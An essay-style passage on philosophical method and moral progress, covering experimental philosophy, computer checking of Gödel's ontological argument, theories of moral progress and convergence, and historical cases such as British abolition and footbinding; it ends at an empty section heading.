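In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across cultures. He also cites studies of children. Four-year-olds hear about a boy who brings home a frog, knowing that it will upset his friend and not caring. They are more inclined to say he upset her intentionally than to say he pleased her intentionally in a version where she likes frogs. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (2020), Knobe adds that even the conflicts people feel between opposing intuitions are stable. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. He had cited 30 studies, and they list 100 that report differences between groups, including ten about the asymmetry in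 the frog example, known as the Knobe effect.

Both sides can be right about most of this, because a pattern can appear everywhere and still be stronger in some places. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which people in all 45 countries tested were more willing to turn the trolley than to push the man off the footbridge. Another study found a weaker preference for saving the greater number among indigenous people in Papua than among Canadians. How a question is worded can matter more than culture. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports on 17 populations in 11 countries. Across cultures, when participants had to say how much evidence a person needed before she knew something, they asked for more if a mistake would be costly, but the stakes made no detectable difference when the story fixed her evidence and they had to say whether she knew.

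Stich and Machery cite two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who found that philosophers judge some cases of knowledge very differently from other academics and the general public. Starmans and Friedman suggest that training in philosophy might create an echo chamber. Philosophers could equally have learned to notice something that others miss, and a survey can't show which explanation is right.

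Experimental philosophers have therefore made progress on what people think, and they corrected an important early mistake. They have made less progress on the philosophical questions. Even if everyone denied that Gettier's Smith has knowledge, philosophers could still ask whether ordinary opinion is the right authority on knowledge.

### Gödel's ontological argument on a computer

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from definitions and logical principles alone. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades. It became known after he showed a sketch to the logician Dana Scott in confidence in 1970 and Scott presented a slightly altered version to a seminar (Benzmüller and Scott 2025, *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*).

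Scott's version starts with "positive" properties, which Gödel left undefined. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and any property that a positive one entails is also positive. It follows that every positive property could belong to something. If a positive property were impossible, it would entail its own negation, so both would be positive, which the first axiom forbids. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Being God-like is itself positive, so a God-like being is possible. Another axiom makes necessary existence positive, so a God-like being would exist necessarily. In the logic Gödel assumed, if it is possible that something exists necessarily, then it does exist.

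Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument into a language that theorem-proving programs can handle, and confirmed that the conclusion follows. They also tried the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* reports that in 2013 the prover Leo-II derived from those axioms a contradiction that had gone unnoticed since the early 1970s. The two researchers took a long time to understand Leo-II's proof.

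The contradiction comes from Gödel's definition of an essence as a property that entails all of a thing's other properties. He left out the requirement that the thing have that property. A self-contradictory property, such as being round and not round, entails every property, so it counts as an essence of every object. Gödel also defined a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Since nothing can be round and not round, nothing can exist necessarily in this sense. But necessary existence is supposed to be a positive property, and every positive property could belong to something. Scott had added the missing requirement without realising that it prevented a contradiction.

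Scott's version is consistent, but *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) confirms that his premises imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened differently. Anyone who believes that a person could have chosen otherwise has to reject at least one of those premises. Later versions of the argument try to avoid this result.

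Computer checking of ontological arguments has become very thorough. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) moved the whole body of work on these variants to a second proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. A comparison tool found all 548 pairs of statements identical. He also recorded which assumptions each theorem uses, and found that Scott's proof needs only a fairly weak modal logic. Automated provers proved 232 of the 294 theorems in a benchmark drawn from this work, each within a minute.

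These results don't show that the axioms are true, or even that "positive" has a clear enough meaning for them to be true. An atheist who learns that the argument is valid can still deny a premise, just as a physicalist can with the zombie argument. A tool can compare two formal versions of an argument, but a person has to judge whether the original formalization captures what Gödel meant, though AI systems are beginning to help with translating arguments into formal logic. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves it to theologians and philosophers to study further the new, simpler variants that computers helped to find.

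### Changing the concepts

Conceptual engineers ask what people should mean by a word instead of what they do mean. The method is meant to help when an ordinary concept is confused or harmful. For example, Sally Haslanger proposed in 2000 that feminists define "woman" partly in terms of social subordination, to help them explain and fight injustice. Rudolf Carnap had earlier recommended replacing vague concepts with exact ones, and Turing's definition of a procedure shows how well this can work.

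Turing's definition succeeded partly because logicians wanted the same thing from it. People want different things from concepts such as gender or freedom, so they disagree about what would count as an improvement. Another objection, which Strawson raised against Carnap, is that answering a question about knowledge with a claim about a newly defined substitute only changes the subject. Cappelen has raised a practical doubt about whether philosophers have much control over what words mean.

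### Are methods the bottleneck?

One argument for blaming philosophy's slow progress on its methods is that some questions were resolved quickly once someone had the right tool. An automated theorem prover found a contradiction in the axioms of Gödel's ontological argument that decades of commentary had missed. Before Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, philosophers could keep proposing and refuting theories of population ethics one at a time, with no way of knowing whether the search was hopeless. If most philosophical questions need new tools of this kind, inventing them would do more good than hiring philosophers to use the existing ones.

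However, each new method also led to disputes about the method itself. Logicians argue about which logic is correct, ethicists about which axiom to give up when a theorem shows that their axioms conflict, and experimental philosophers about what surveys can show. Some philosophers, including Cappelen, deny that philosophy relies on intuitions at all. If they are right, much of the experimental work is irrelevant. These disputes take up time that philosophers could spend on questions such as free will.

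This objection has some force, but it is weaker than it seems. Scientists also argue about methods, and psychologists kept making discoveries while they argued about replication. Philosophers have also made progress much more easily on some of the new disputes than on the old ones. In 2001, the claim that East Asians lack the Gettier intuition looked like a serious threat to epistemology, but after several larger studies, few people would now defend it in its original form.

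A more serious limitation is that these methods don't show which premises are true. Formal methods show what follows from a set of premises, and surveys show how many people accept them. To decide which are true, philosophers go back to weighing judgments against principles, as in reflective equilibrium. They lack a reliable way to choose between premises that reasonable people dispute, and nobody knows whether one exists.

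### Measuring acceleration

Tracking which old questions got agreed answers could also show whether a method sped philosophy up. Researchers would compare the rate of answers before and after the method appeared, and compare questions it suited with questions it didn't. The rate could be the number of questions settled per thousand years of philosophers' combined work on them, since the profession grew enormously in the twentieth century and more answers might simply reflect more people.

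The measurement would be hard even if historians agreed on a list of old questions. New methods also create questions, such as whether Arrhenius's conditions can be weakened. These are often easy to answer with the method that produced them, so counting them would exaggerate the gain. Philosophers also apply a new method first where they expect it to work, so comparing suitable questions with unsuitable ones would partly measure how well they chose where to use it.

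Philosophers may also have settled too few questions to show whether a new method changed the rate of progress. Suppose they settled five big questions in the fifty years before a method arrived and ten in the fifty years after, with the same amount of work in each period. Even if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

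In a smaller, more feasible experiment, researchers could plant errors in a few hundred published arguments, give half the participating philosophers a theorem prover and someone trained to use it, and compare how many errors each group found per hour. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, which would show whether provers help philosophers catch mistakes faster. Even catching every mistake in an argument, though, wouldn't tell a philosopher whether to believe its premises.

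## Theories of moral progress and of moral convergence

Philosophers have no reliable way to choose between moral premises, but people's moral beliefs have changed enormously over the past three centuries. Theories of moral progress try to explain what made these changes improvements, and most also try to explain why they happened. The causes matter for predicting whether progress will continue. If people changed their minds because they noticed moral truths, they may well notice more, but if they changed because they had become richer and safer, they might change back in harder times.

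### Wider circles, deeper concepts and better rules

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that moral progress comes from applying reason to instincts that evolved for other purposes. Natural selection gave people a tendency to help relatives, people who return favours and, to some extent, members of their own group. But anyone who has to justify her conduct to the group needs a better reason than "it benefits me". Once she accepts that her interests count no more than her neighbour's, she can ask why her neighbour's should count more than a foreigner's. Singer compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. In his view, morality improves as people give equal consideration to the interests of more beings, eventually including every being that can suffer.

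Logic alone doesn't lead anyone to widen their moral concern. A person who respects only her own tribe is consistent if she thinks that belonging to the tribe matters morally, and the claim that it doesn't matter is itself a moral premise. Consistency can also lead people in the wrong direction. Someone who sees no relevant difference between dogs and pigs could start eating dogs instead of giving up pork.

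Michele Moody-Adams thinks people make moral progress by understanding more deeply the concepts they already have. On her view, there is more to justice than anyone has yet grasped, and reformers show others what they have missed. Martin Luther King's appeal to the Declaration of Independence fits this view well, since he asked white Americans to honour a principle they already professed. Moody-Adams thinks slaveholders had the ideas they needed to see that slavery was wrong. She blames much past wrongdoing on "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know what one could and should know. If she is right, a lack of new moral theory seldom held back moral progress. But segregationists also claimed to understand equality, so she needs a way to tell a deeper understanding from a merely different one. Some useful concepts also look new. Nobody spoke of genocide before the 1940s or of sexual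 harassment before the 1970s, though Moody-Adams could regard both as applications of older ideas.

Philip Kitcher treats morality as a social technology. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he suggests that our ancestors lived in small bands whose members often ignored one another's needs, and spent a lot of time making peace after the quarrels that followed. At least 50,000 years ago, they began to agree on rules. For Kitcher, a new set of rules is better if it deals with this neglect more fully, or solves problems that the old rules created. He defines moral truth in terms of this progress, so that a moral claim is true if it keeps its place as the rules go on improving. He doesn't suppose that the rules were approaching a truth that already existed.

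A stable caste society might prevent quarrels very effectively, so it seems to succeed by Kitcher's standard. He can answer that it ignores the needs of the lower castes, but then he has to assume that their needs count. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, accepts much of Kitcher's account but argues that moral realism is needed to explain why ethics works as a social technology.

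### Inclusive morality as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, doubt that all moral progress is of one kind. Buchanan's typology has ten entries, including better compliance with valid norms, better moral concepts, better reasoning and a better understanding of who has moral standing. It also includes "proper demoralization", which happens when people stop condemning something that was never wrong. The typology can accommodate both Singer's circle and Moody-Adams's concepts. But it has no rule for weighing one kind of progress against another, so we can't use it to judge whether a society improved overall if its moral concepts got better but its compliance with valid norms got worse.

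Buchanan and Powell's explanation of moral progress concentrates on inclusiveness. They propose that hostility to outsiders works much like the armour of some water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it is worthwhile only when there is danger. In the environment where humans evolved, strangers could bring disease, violence and competition for food, but also trade, marriage partners and allies. Groups that could adjust to either situation would have done better than groups that were always hostile. On this view, inclusive morality is a "luxury good", likely to become widespread and stable only where people have escaped those harsh conditions.

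People can therefore lose what they have gained. Buchanan and Powell argue that a false belief in danger has much the same effect as real danger, and that such beliefs spread easily. For our ancestors, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a missed opportunity, so evolution favoured too much suspicion over too little. Politicians can exploit this. In Nazi Germany, a manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

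Safety alone doesn't produce moral reform, so Buchanan and Powell add a human capacity to examine and change norms, which they call open-ended normativity. Gibbard, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, finds the link between harsh conditions and exclusion highly plausible, but thinks this capacity leaves a lot unexplained. People can examine a norm and replace it with a worse one, so a full theory would have to explain why they find some moral thoughts convincing and dismiss others. According to Buchanan and Powell's *Reply to Comments*, some critics question whether greater inclusion is progress, and others think that any theory of moral progress must first assume a moral theory.

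### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

None of these accounts needs moral realism, though Singer's and Moody-Adams's are compatible with it. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the history of moral change is evidence for realism. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. His argument runs as follows:

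1. Over the centuries, societies across the world have become more liberal on many issues.
2. Biological evolution can't explain this trend.
3. Cultural explanations can't explain it without large coincidences.
4. If liberal values are true, and people have even a weak ability to recognise moral truths, the trend is what one would expect.
5. So, until someone finds a better explanation, the trend supports the view that liberal values are objectively true.

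For the first step, Huemer cites changes in war, torture, slavery, votes for women and colonial rule. By his figures, the European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and about half the world's countries are democracies, up from none in 1800.

The second step is a reply to debunking arguments, according to which a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. The best known is Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" of 2006. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for example by making them care about their children. A realist can say that selection had no connection with moral truth, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near right. Or she can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. But biologists have a simpler explanation. Parents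 who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring was objectively good. Street concludes that moral truth, if there is any, depends on our attitudes.

Huemer welcomes this evolutionary explanation for illiberal beliefs, such as the belief that one's own tribe matters most, because it gives people a reason to distrust them. For liberal beliefs, he thinks all three of the debunker's options fail. If liberal values always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long ago. If they never did, natural selection doesn't explain them. If they began to help only recently, they spread too quickly for natural selection to be the cause. Racism declined in America in the 1960s, for example, without a gene for it disappearing from the population.

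Culture changes faster than genes, but Huemer thinks anyone who explains moral change by culture has to say why so many changes fit together, went in one direction for centuries and happened nearly everywhere. Industry might explain the end of slavery, but he finds it hard to believe that separate economic causes also happened to favour votes for women and the end of torture. His own explanation relies on reformers who are slightly less biased than the people around them. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further.

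Huemer also has to explain how a moral fact could influence history, since injustice itself doesn't cause anything. He answers that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, people were likely to recognise this eventually and abolish it. He compares moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge, because numbers don't cause anything either. But this comparison shows at most that moral knowledge is possible. His explanation depends mainly on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which the critics deny.

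### Other explanations of the trend

*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) attributes the trend to self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being dominated. Many anthropologists think that early hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and enforced equality, at least among men, and that agriculture brought hierarchy back. If so, the modern trend is partly a return to an older arrangement, as subjects regained the power to resist. When one group wins better treatment, others demand the same. Contact and safety also make people more sensitive to suffering.

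Some of Huemer's evidence may not reflect a change in values. Cofnas notes that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, though nobody thinks Americans have become more opposed to murder. In one comparison, 13.4% of hunter-gatherer skeletons showed signs of violent injury, but only 2.7% of skeletons from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities did. Cofnas attributes the lower rate in the cities to governments that kept the peace.

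He also asks why, if the American revolutionaries had recognised a truth about equality, they didn't apply it to their slaves. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Huemer's reformers, like Locke, see only a little further than their society. Empathy is harder to assess. A realist could say that empathy is how people perceive moral truth. Cofnas replies that natural selection explains empathy by the benefits of helping relatives and exchanging favours, so the realist has to show why empathy should also reveal moral truths, which brings the argument back to Street's dilemma.

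Wealth is another possible explanation. Huemer considers whether people might have genes that make them more liberal when prosperous and secure, which is close to Buchanan and Powell's proposal. He objects that aristocrats were prosperous and secure, yet oppressed everyone else. Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* has a good answer, which is that a society's wealth can have different effects from an individual's. For example, rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number of children. Hanson thinks rising wealth fits the data on values much better than a slow discovery of moral truth does. Wealth, trade and education could also have affected many issues at once, and campaigners for one cause borrowed arguments from another. The changes were therefore not as independent as Huemer's coincidence argument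 requires.

To use invented numbers, if a trend like this had a 60% chance of occurring under realism and a 10% chance under anti-realism, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of realism by six. If wealth and self-interest could explain the trend well enough to raise the second figure to 50%, observing it would multiply the odds by only 1.2. Huemer's argument is therefore much weaker once anti-realists have a decent explanation, even if it isn't the best one. Sauer, for example, explains moral progress by cultural evolution, in which institutions store and gradually improve norms.

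The trend itself is also less certain than Huemer suggests. Hanson points out that values can change without converging. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe, but Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, has reported a global decline every year since 2006. This evidence covers only a few decades, so it can't refute a claim about centuries, but it makes the trend harder to treat as a law.

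People are also poorly placed to judge whether the trend was an improvement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that whatever values history had led to, the people who ended up with them would approve of them. Had the Soviet Union won the Cold War, people might now be describing a long march towards authoritarian truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

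Huemer can still reasonably reply that liberal beliefs often require people to give up an advantage or stop favouring their own group, so these beliefs don't look like the product of a bias. Self-interest can explain why slaves wanted freedom, but it is a weaker explanation of why comfortable strangers campaigned for them. However, as *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues against the realist Michael Smith, people's views can converge through causes that have nothing to do with reasoning. Realists therefore need separate evidence that people changed their minds for the right reasons.

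### Parfit's two hopes

Derek Parfit hoped that moral theories, as well as ordinary moral beliefs, would converge. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories agree. In his version, Kantians say that people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Contractualists appeal to principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists appeal to the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

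Parfit's main argument goes from the Kantian theory to the consequentialist one. Everyone has impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best. Some people would be worse off under those principles, but he thinks their personal reasons to reject them are never decisive. For example, a man could rationally give up his life to save several strangers, even if he could also rationally refuse. So everyone could rationally choose the best principles. No significantly worse set would be acceptable to everyone, and Kantians should therefore follow the same principles as rule consequentialists.

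Critics can deny that the losers would always have sufficient reason to agree. Susan Wolf questioned whether the traditions need to be combined into a single theory, since each may express something valuable that the others leave out. Parfit also left out act consequentialists, who think a person should break even the best rules when doing so would have better results. People who accept his combined theory can still disagree about which outcomes are best, including on the questions about population size that Parfit never managed to answer. His argument has not led philosophers to agree so far, since those surveyed in 2020 were split almost evenly between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

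Parfit's other hope rested on how new non-religious ethics was. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. Since nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree, as in mathematics, he thought it was "not irrational to have high hopes".

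This is a fair reply to someone who infers from 2,500 years of disagreement that ethics is hopeless. But Greek and Chinese thinkers argued about how to live long before 1960, often without relying on a god, and religious philosophers such as Aquinas made many arguments that an atheist can assess. A young subject can also be intractable. Parfit was remarking on how little anyone could predict, and more than four decades later ethicists have produced many new theories and theorems but little agreement on the main question. That should lower hopes somewhat, though forty years is a short time.

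Parfit thought agreement mattered for realism too. He claimed that people who knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs. He accepted that deep disagreement among such people would be a serious problem for his view. The claim is hard to test, because a realist can always blame any remaining disagreement on an undetected distortion.

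### Would people agree if they reflected for longer?

In an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that under reasonably good conditions most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They assume, from an earlier essay in the series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so near agreement may not be enough.

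People with very different values now agree about the importance of health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing malaria. With much better technology, the first might aim for beings in constant bliss who hardly want anything, which the second would regard as a waste. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres must still be close, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction puts them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have so far done very little moral reflection, and that their views may likewise end up far apart as they do more.

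The essay predicts that moral convergence will be difficult whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may strike most people as alien, and people who learned what it required might not want to do it. If it is false, different people may reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The essay grants that superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or reject conclusions they would have reached only after a million years of thought.

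The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection mostly leads people in different directions. But if most moral disagreement comes from mistakes, reflection should bring people closer together, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. The case for doubt also depends heavily on the target being narrow. People can decide whether to ban a cruel practice without agreeing about the best possible use of a galaxy, so the essay gives much less reason for pessimism about questions like that.

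MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rule out broad agreement. They find it less plausible that humans would all agree with one another while aliens and AI systems reached different conclusions, because shared human preferences are too vague to determine one precise view. They think that if humans converge, it will probably be because something about the arguments or the experiences themselves leads any thinker towards the same answer.

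### Bargaining without agreement

People who still disagree after reflecting can bargain, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more promising route to a very good future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. People can also share resources by creating something that both sides value, such as a society whose members are very happy and very wise.

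Bargaining works less well when two groups each want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes. If each controls half the resources, each can expect to get about half of what it wants. If they find a shared use that is 90% as good for each group as its favourite use, both get 90% of what they want. According to the essay, such compromises are unlikely when the goals are highly specific.

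Threats could undo the gains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from someone who does. Bargains also reflect each side's power, whether or not its view is correct. Chickens can't bargain, so they depend on people who are willing to give something up for them. If a few people hold all the power, the correct view may have no supporter among them. After weighing these considerations, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, provided humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it could be. He had earlier put it below 1%.

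Bargaining would make it less urgent to finish moral philosophy, because the parties could reach a deal without settling who is right. But they would still have to decide who gets a share, how large each share should be and which threats to forbid, and people disagree about those ethical questions too.

### What the theories predict about the past

The theories of moral progress lead to different expectations about historical cases.

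| Account | What cases of reform should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Concern spreads when people hear arguments for treating like cases alike, and reaches beings that can't defend themselves | Concern narrows where people are safe and free to argue |
| Moody-Adams | Reformers appeal to ideals that their opponents already profess | People needed a moral idea that nobody yet had |
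| Kitcher | People whose needs the rules neglect complain, and the new rules reduce conflict | Reforms widely seen as progress solve no problem in social life |
| Buchanan and Powell | Inclusion grows with security and shrinks when people feel threatened | Inclusion lasts among people who feel threatened by outsiders |
| Huemer | Separate societies move the same way, led by their less biased members | Societies with little contact drift towards opposite values |
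| Cofnas | Groups win better treatment as they gain power or sympathy | People give up a lot for strangers who have neither |

Many cases will fit several rows. The end of a cruel practice in a rich, peaceful country after a campaign by its victims is compatible with all six accounts. A case would be more informative if a powerful group knowingly gave up something valuable for people who couldn't force it to, or if the arguments for a reform were well known for centuries before anyone acted on them. Evidence from separate societies would be especially useful for testing Huemer's account, but few societies were isolated from one another in the last two centuries, when most of the changes he cites took place.

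## Historical cases of moral change and what caused them

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in its colonies in 1833. It gave up a trade it dominated for the benefit of people who had no vote, long after most Britons had come to think slavery wrong. This makes abolition a good case for testing theories of moral change, and historians have argued about its causes since the 1940s.

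### The campaign against British slavery

According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but no significant group was ready to act against it before the early 1780s. In 1787 a committee in London began to coordinate a national campaign. Its supporters sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and another 519 in 1791–92, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a boycott of slave-grown sugar that drew in people of different classes and churches. The House of Commons voted to end the slave trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked the bill. Revolutionary France then abolished slavery, and frightened British conservatives began to associate abolition with revolution.

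According to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, abolition bills had failed eleven times in fifteen years by 1805. The government introduced its own bill in January 1807. The Lords backed it by 100 votes to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16.

Abolitionists had expected planters to treat their slaves better once the slave trade ended and they could no longer replace them. The planters did not, and about 700,000 people remained enslaved in the British West Indies. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, describes what followed, starting with a new campaign in 1823. Around Christmas 1831, some 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and reports of the brutal response led to calls in the Commons for immediate emancipation. A reform then removed many of the seats that planters' allies had controlled, and in the 1832 election soon after, voters chose more than 200 candidates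 who had pledged to end slavery. Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions in 1833. The Act passed that August gave slave owners £20 million, or 40% of the government's spending that year, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Adults had to keep working unpaid for their former owners until 1838. The government finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015, according to The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*.

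Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort took about 5,000 British lives and 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Patrols, diplomacy and compensation account for only 0.14 percentage points of that 1.8%. Most of the rest is an estimate of lost trade, which depends on what British merchants would otherwise have earned. The results came slowly. The historian David Eltis estimates that without British pressure traders would have shipped another 290,000 Africans across the Atlantic (his work is reviewed by David Brion Davis in The New York Review of Books). About 2.25 million still arrived between 1811 and 1860.

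### Declining profits, or a costly sacrifice?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Parliament abolished slavery because British capitalism no longer needed it. In his account, the sugar colonies had been in decline since the American War of Independence and survived only on protective duties. If he was right, we can learn little about moral progress from abolition, because the moral arguments merely accompanied a decision that suited Britain.

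In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed the claim that the West Indian colonies were declining before abolition, and most historians now think he was right. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in 1803–07, at 21%. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 but only 15% by 1850, after Britain had cut off their supply of labour. Drescher argues that a mobilised public forced the government to act against the country's economic interest. Davis points out that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the colonies were declining. MPs who believed this may have underestimated the cost of abolition. But some supporters clearly expected to lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

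Reassessing Williams 75 years on, Burnard still finds especially persuasive his argument that all sections of British society supported the planters until 1763. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) offer evidence for a subtler economic explanation in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*. They matched about 12,000 antislavery petitions to English parishes and found that industrialising places sent more of them. MPs with manufacturing interests were also more likely to vote against the slave owners in 1833. Only one of these MPs had a link to a plantation, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests. But financial interest doesn't explain all the votes, since only 7% of titled MPs had such links and they were no keener on abolition than the merchants. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already held liberal values. On this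 account, economic growth contributed more by giving these people influence than by changing minds.

### Politics, religion and reputation

None of this explains why the campaign began in the 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown credits the American Revolution. Slavery had benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so nobody with influence had much reason to raise the subject. In the 1770s, however, American patriots blamed British slave merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Opposing slavery became a way to claim moral superiority, and Quakers, evangelicals and politicians with very different views of the empire could all use the cause. Brown thinks people seldom act on their moral views. He knows of only one abolitionist, Anthony Benezet, who cared about abolition more than any other purpose, though he doesn't think the others were insincere.

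Brown also thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. According to 80,000 Hours, one of his reasons is that a lasting movement against slavery arose only once, whereas an inevitable change should have begun independently several times. This is suggestive but not conclusive. Enslaved people in Haiti ended slavery there by force in the 1790s, before Parliament acted. And because Britain then pressed other countries to abolish slavery, nobody can tell which of them would later have done so on their own.

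According to Kaufmann and Pape, Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement. Many feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as one corrupt system that oppressed them too. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21% of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that a society will almost never accept such costs purely for the sake of foreigners, and is more likely to accept them as part of a campaign to reform itself. Moral conviction still mattered in Parliament. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor behind votes to keep the naval patrols.

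### Protest as a correction to moral reasoning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how people came to reason better about slavery. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she argues that powerful people are biased towards rules that suit them, and that discussion alone seldom corrects this. The French philosopher Condorcet demanded equal rights for women at once but wanted to free slaves over several decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. American slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were better off than workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers were not moving south to become slaves. She compares protest by oppressed people to the precautions against bias in a drug trial, which make a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing that it is true.

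Her account fits 1833 better than 1807, since the Jamaican revolt pushed MPs towards immediate emancipation. It also fits Brown's observation that the abolitionists never asked enslaved people what they wanted. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation as an experiment whose terms the freed people contested. The abolitionists had predicted that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves, but freed people refused to work under plantation conditions and sugar became more expensive. Britain still did not bring slavery back, so the moral case evidently didn't depend on the price of sugar.

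Protest by the victims can't always be necessary, because Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Mass protest doesn't always favour the better side either. White southerners organised on a large scale against desegregation, and by 1909 British opponents of votes for women had collected more than 300,000 signatures. Anderson could reply that protest by people who bear a burden is better evidence than protest by people who fear losing a privilege. That seems right, but telling the two apart takes ordinary moral reasoning.

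### Footbinding and the duel

Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that people had known the moral arguments against duelling, footbinding and slavery for a long time before these practices ended. What changed, he thinks, was people's sense of what was honourable. Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, and attempts to ban it had failed. In 1898 an official, Kang Youwei, told the emperor that nothing did more to make China an object of ridicule. The new republic banned footbinding in 1912. One study of a conservative rural area south of Beijing put the share of bound feet at 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (The figures presumably refer to young girls, since an adult's bound feet don't recover.)

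Footbinding could end this quickly because each family's choice depended on what other families did. Parents who left a daughter's feet unbound risked leaving her without a husband, even if every other family disliked the custom too. Reformers therefore asked parents to promise not to bind their daughters' feet and to let their sons marry women with unbound feet. Once enough families had promised, parents no longer needed to bind a daughter's feet for her to marry. Some researchers argue instead that binding kept girls at home spinning and weaving, and that it ended because factory cloth made this work worthless.

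The duel died out more gradually. Duelling was already illegal in 1829, when the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with an earl who had accused him of dishonesty. Appiah thinks the practice ended because people began to laugh at it and because merchants and lawyers took it up, so it no longer distinguished gentlemen from others. Davis, reviewing Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, replies that changes in the class system gave the old moral arguments new force. He also thinks Appiah underrates how much moral argument itself changed. Kang's claims about weak children and national competition were apparently new, and British abolitionists drew on a new religious concern with cruelty and suffering.

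### Votes for women and same-sex marriage

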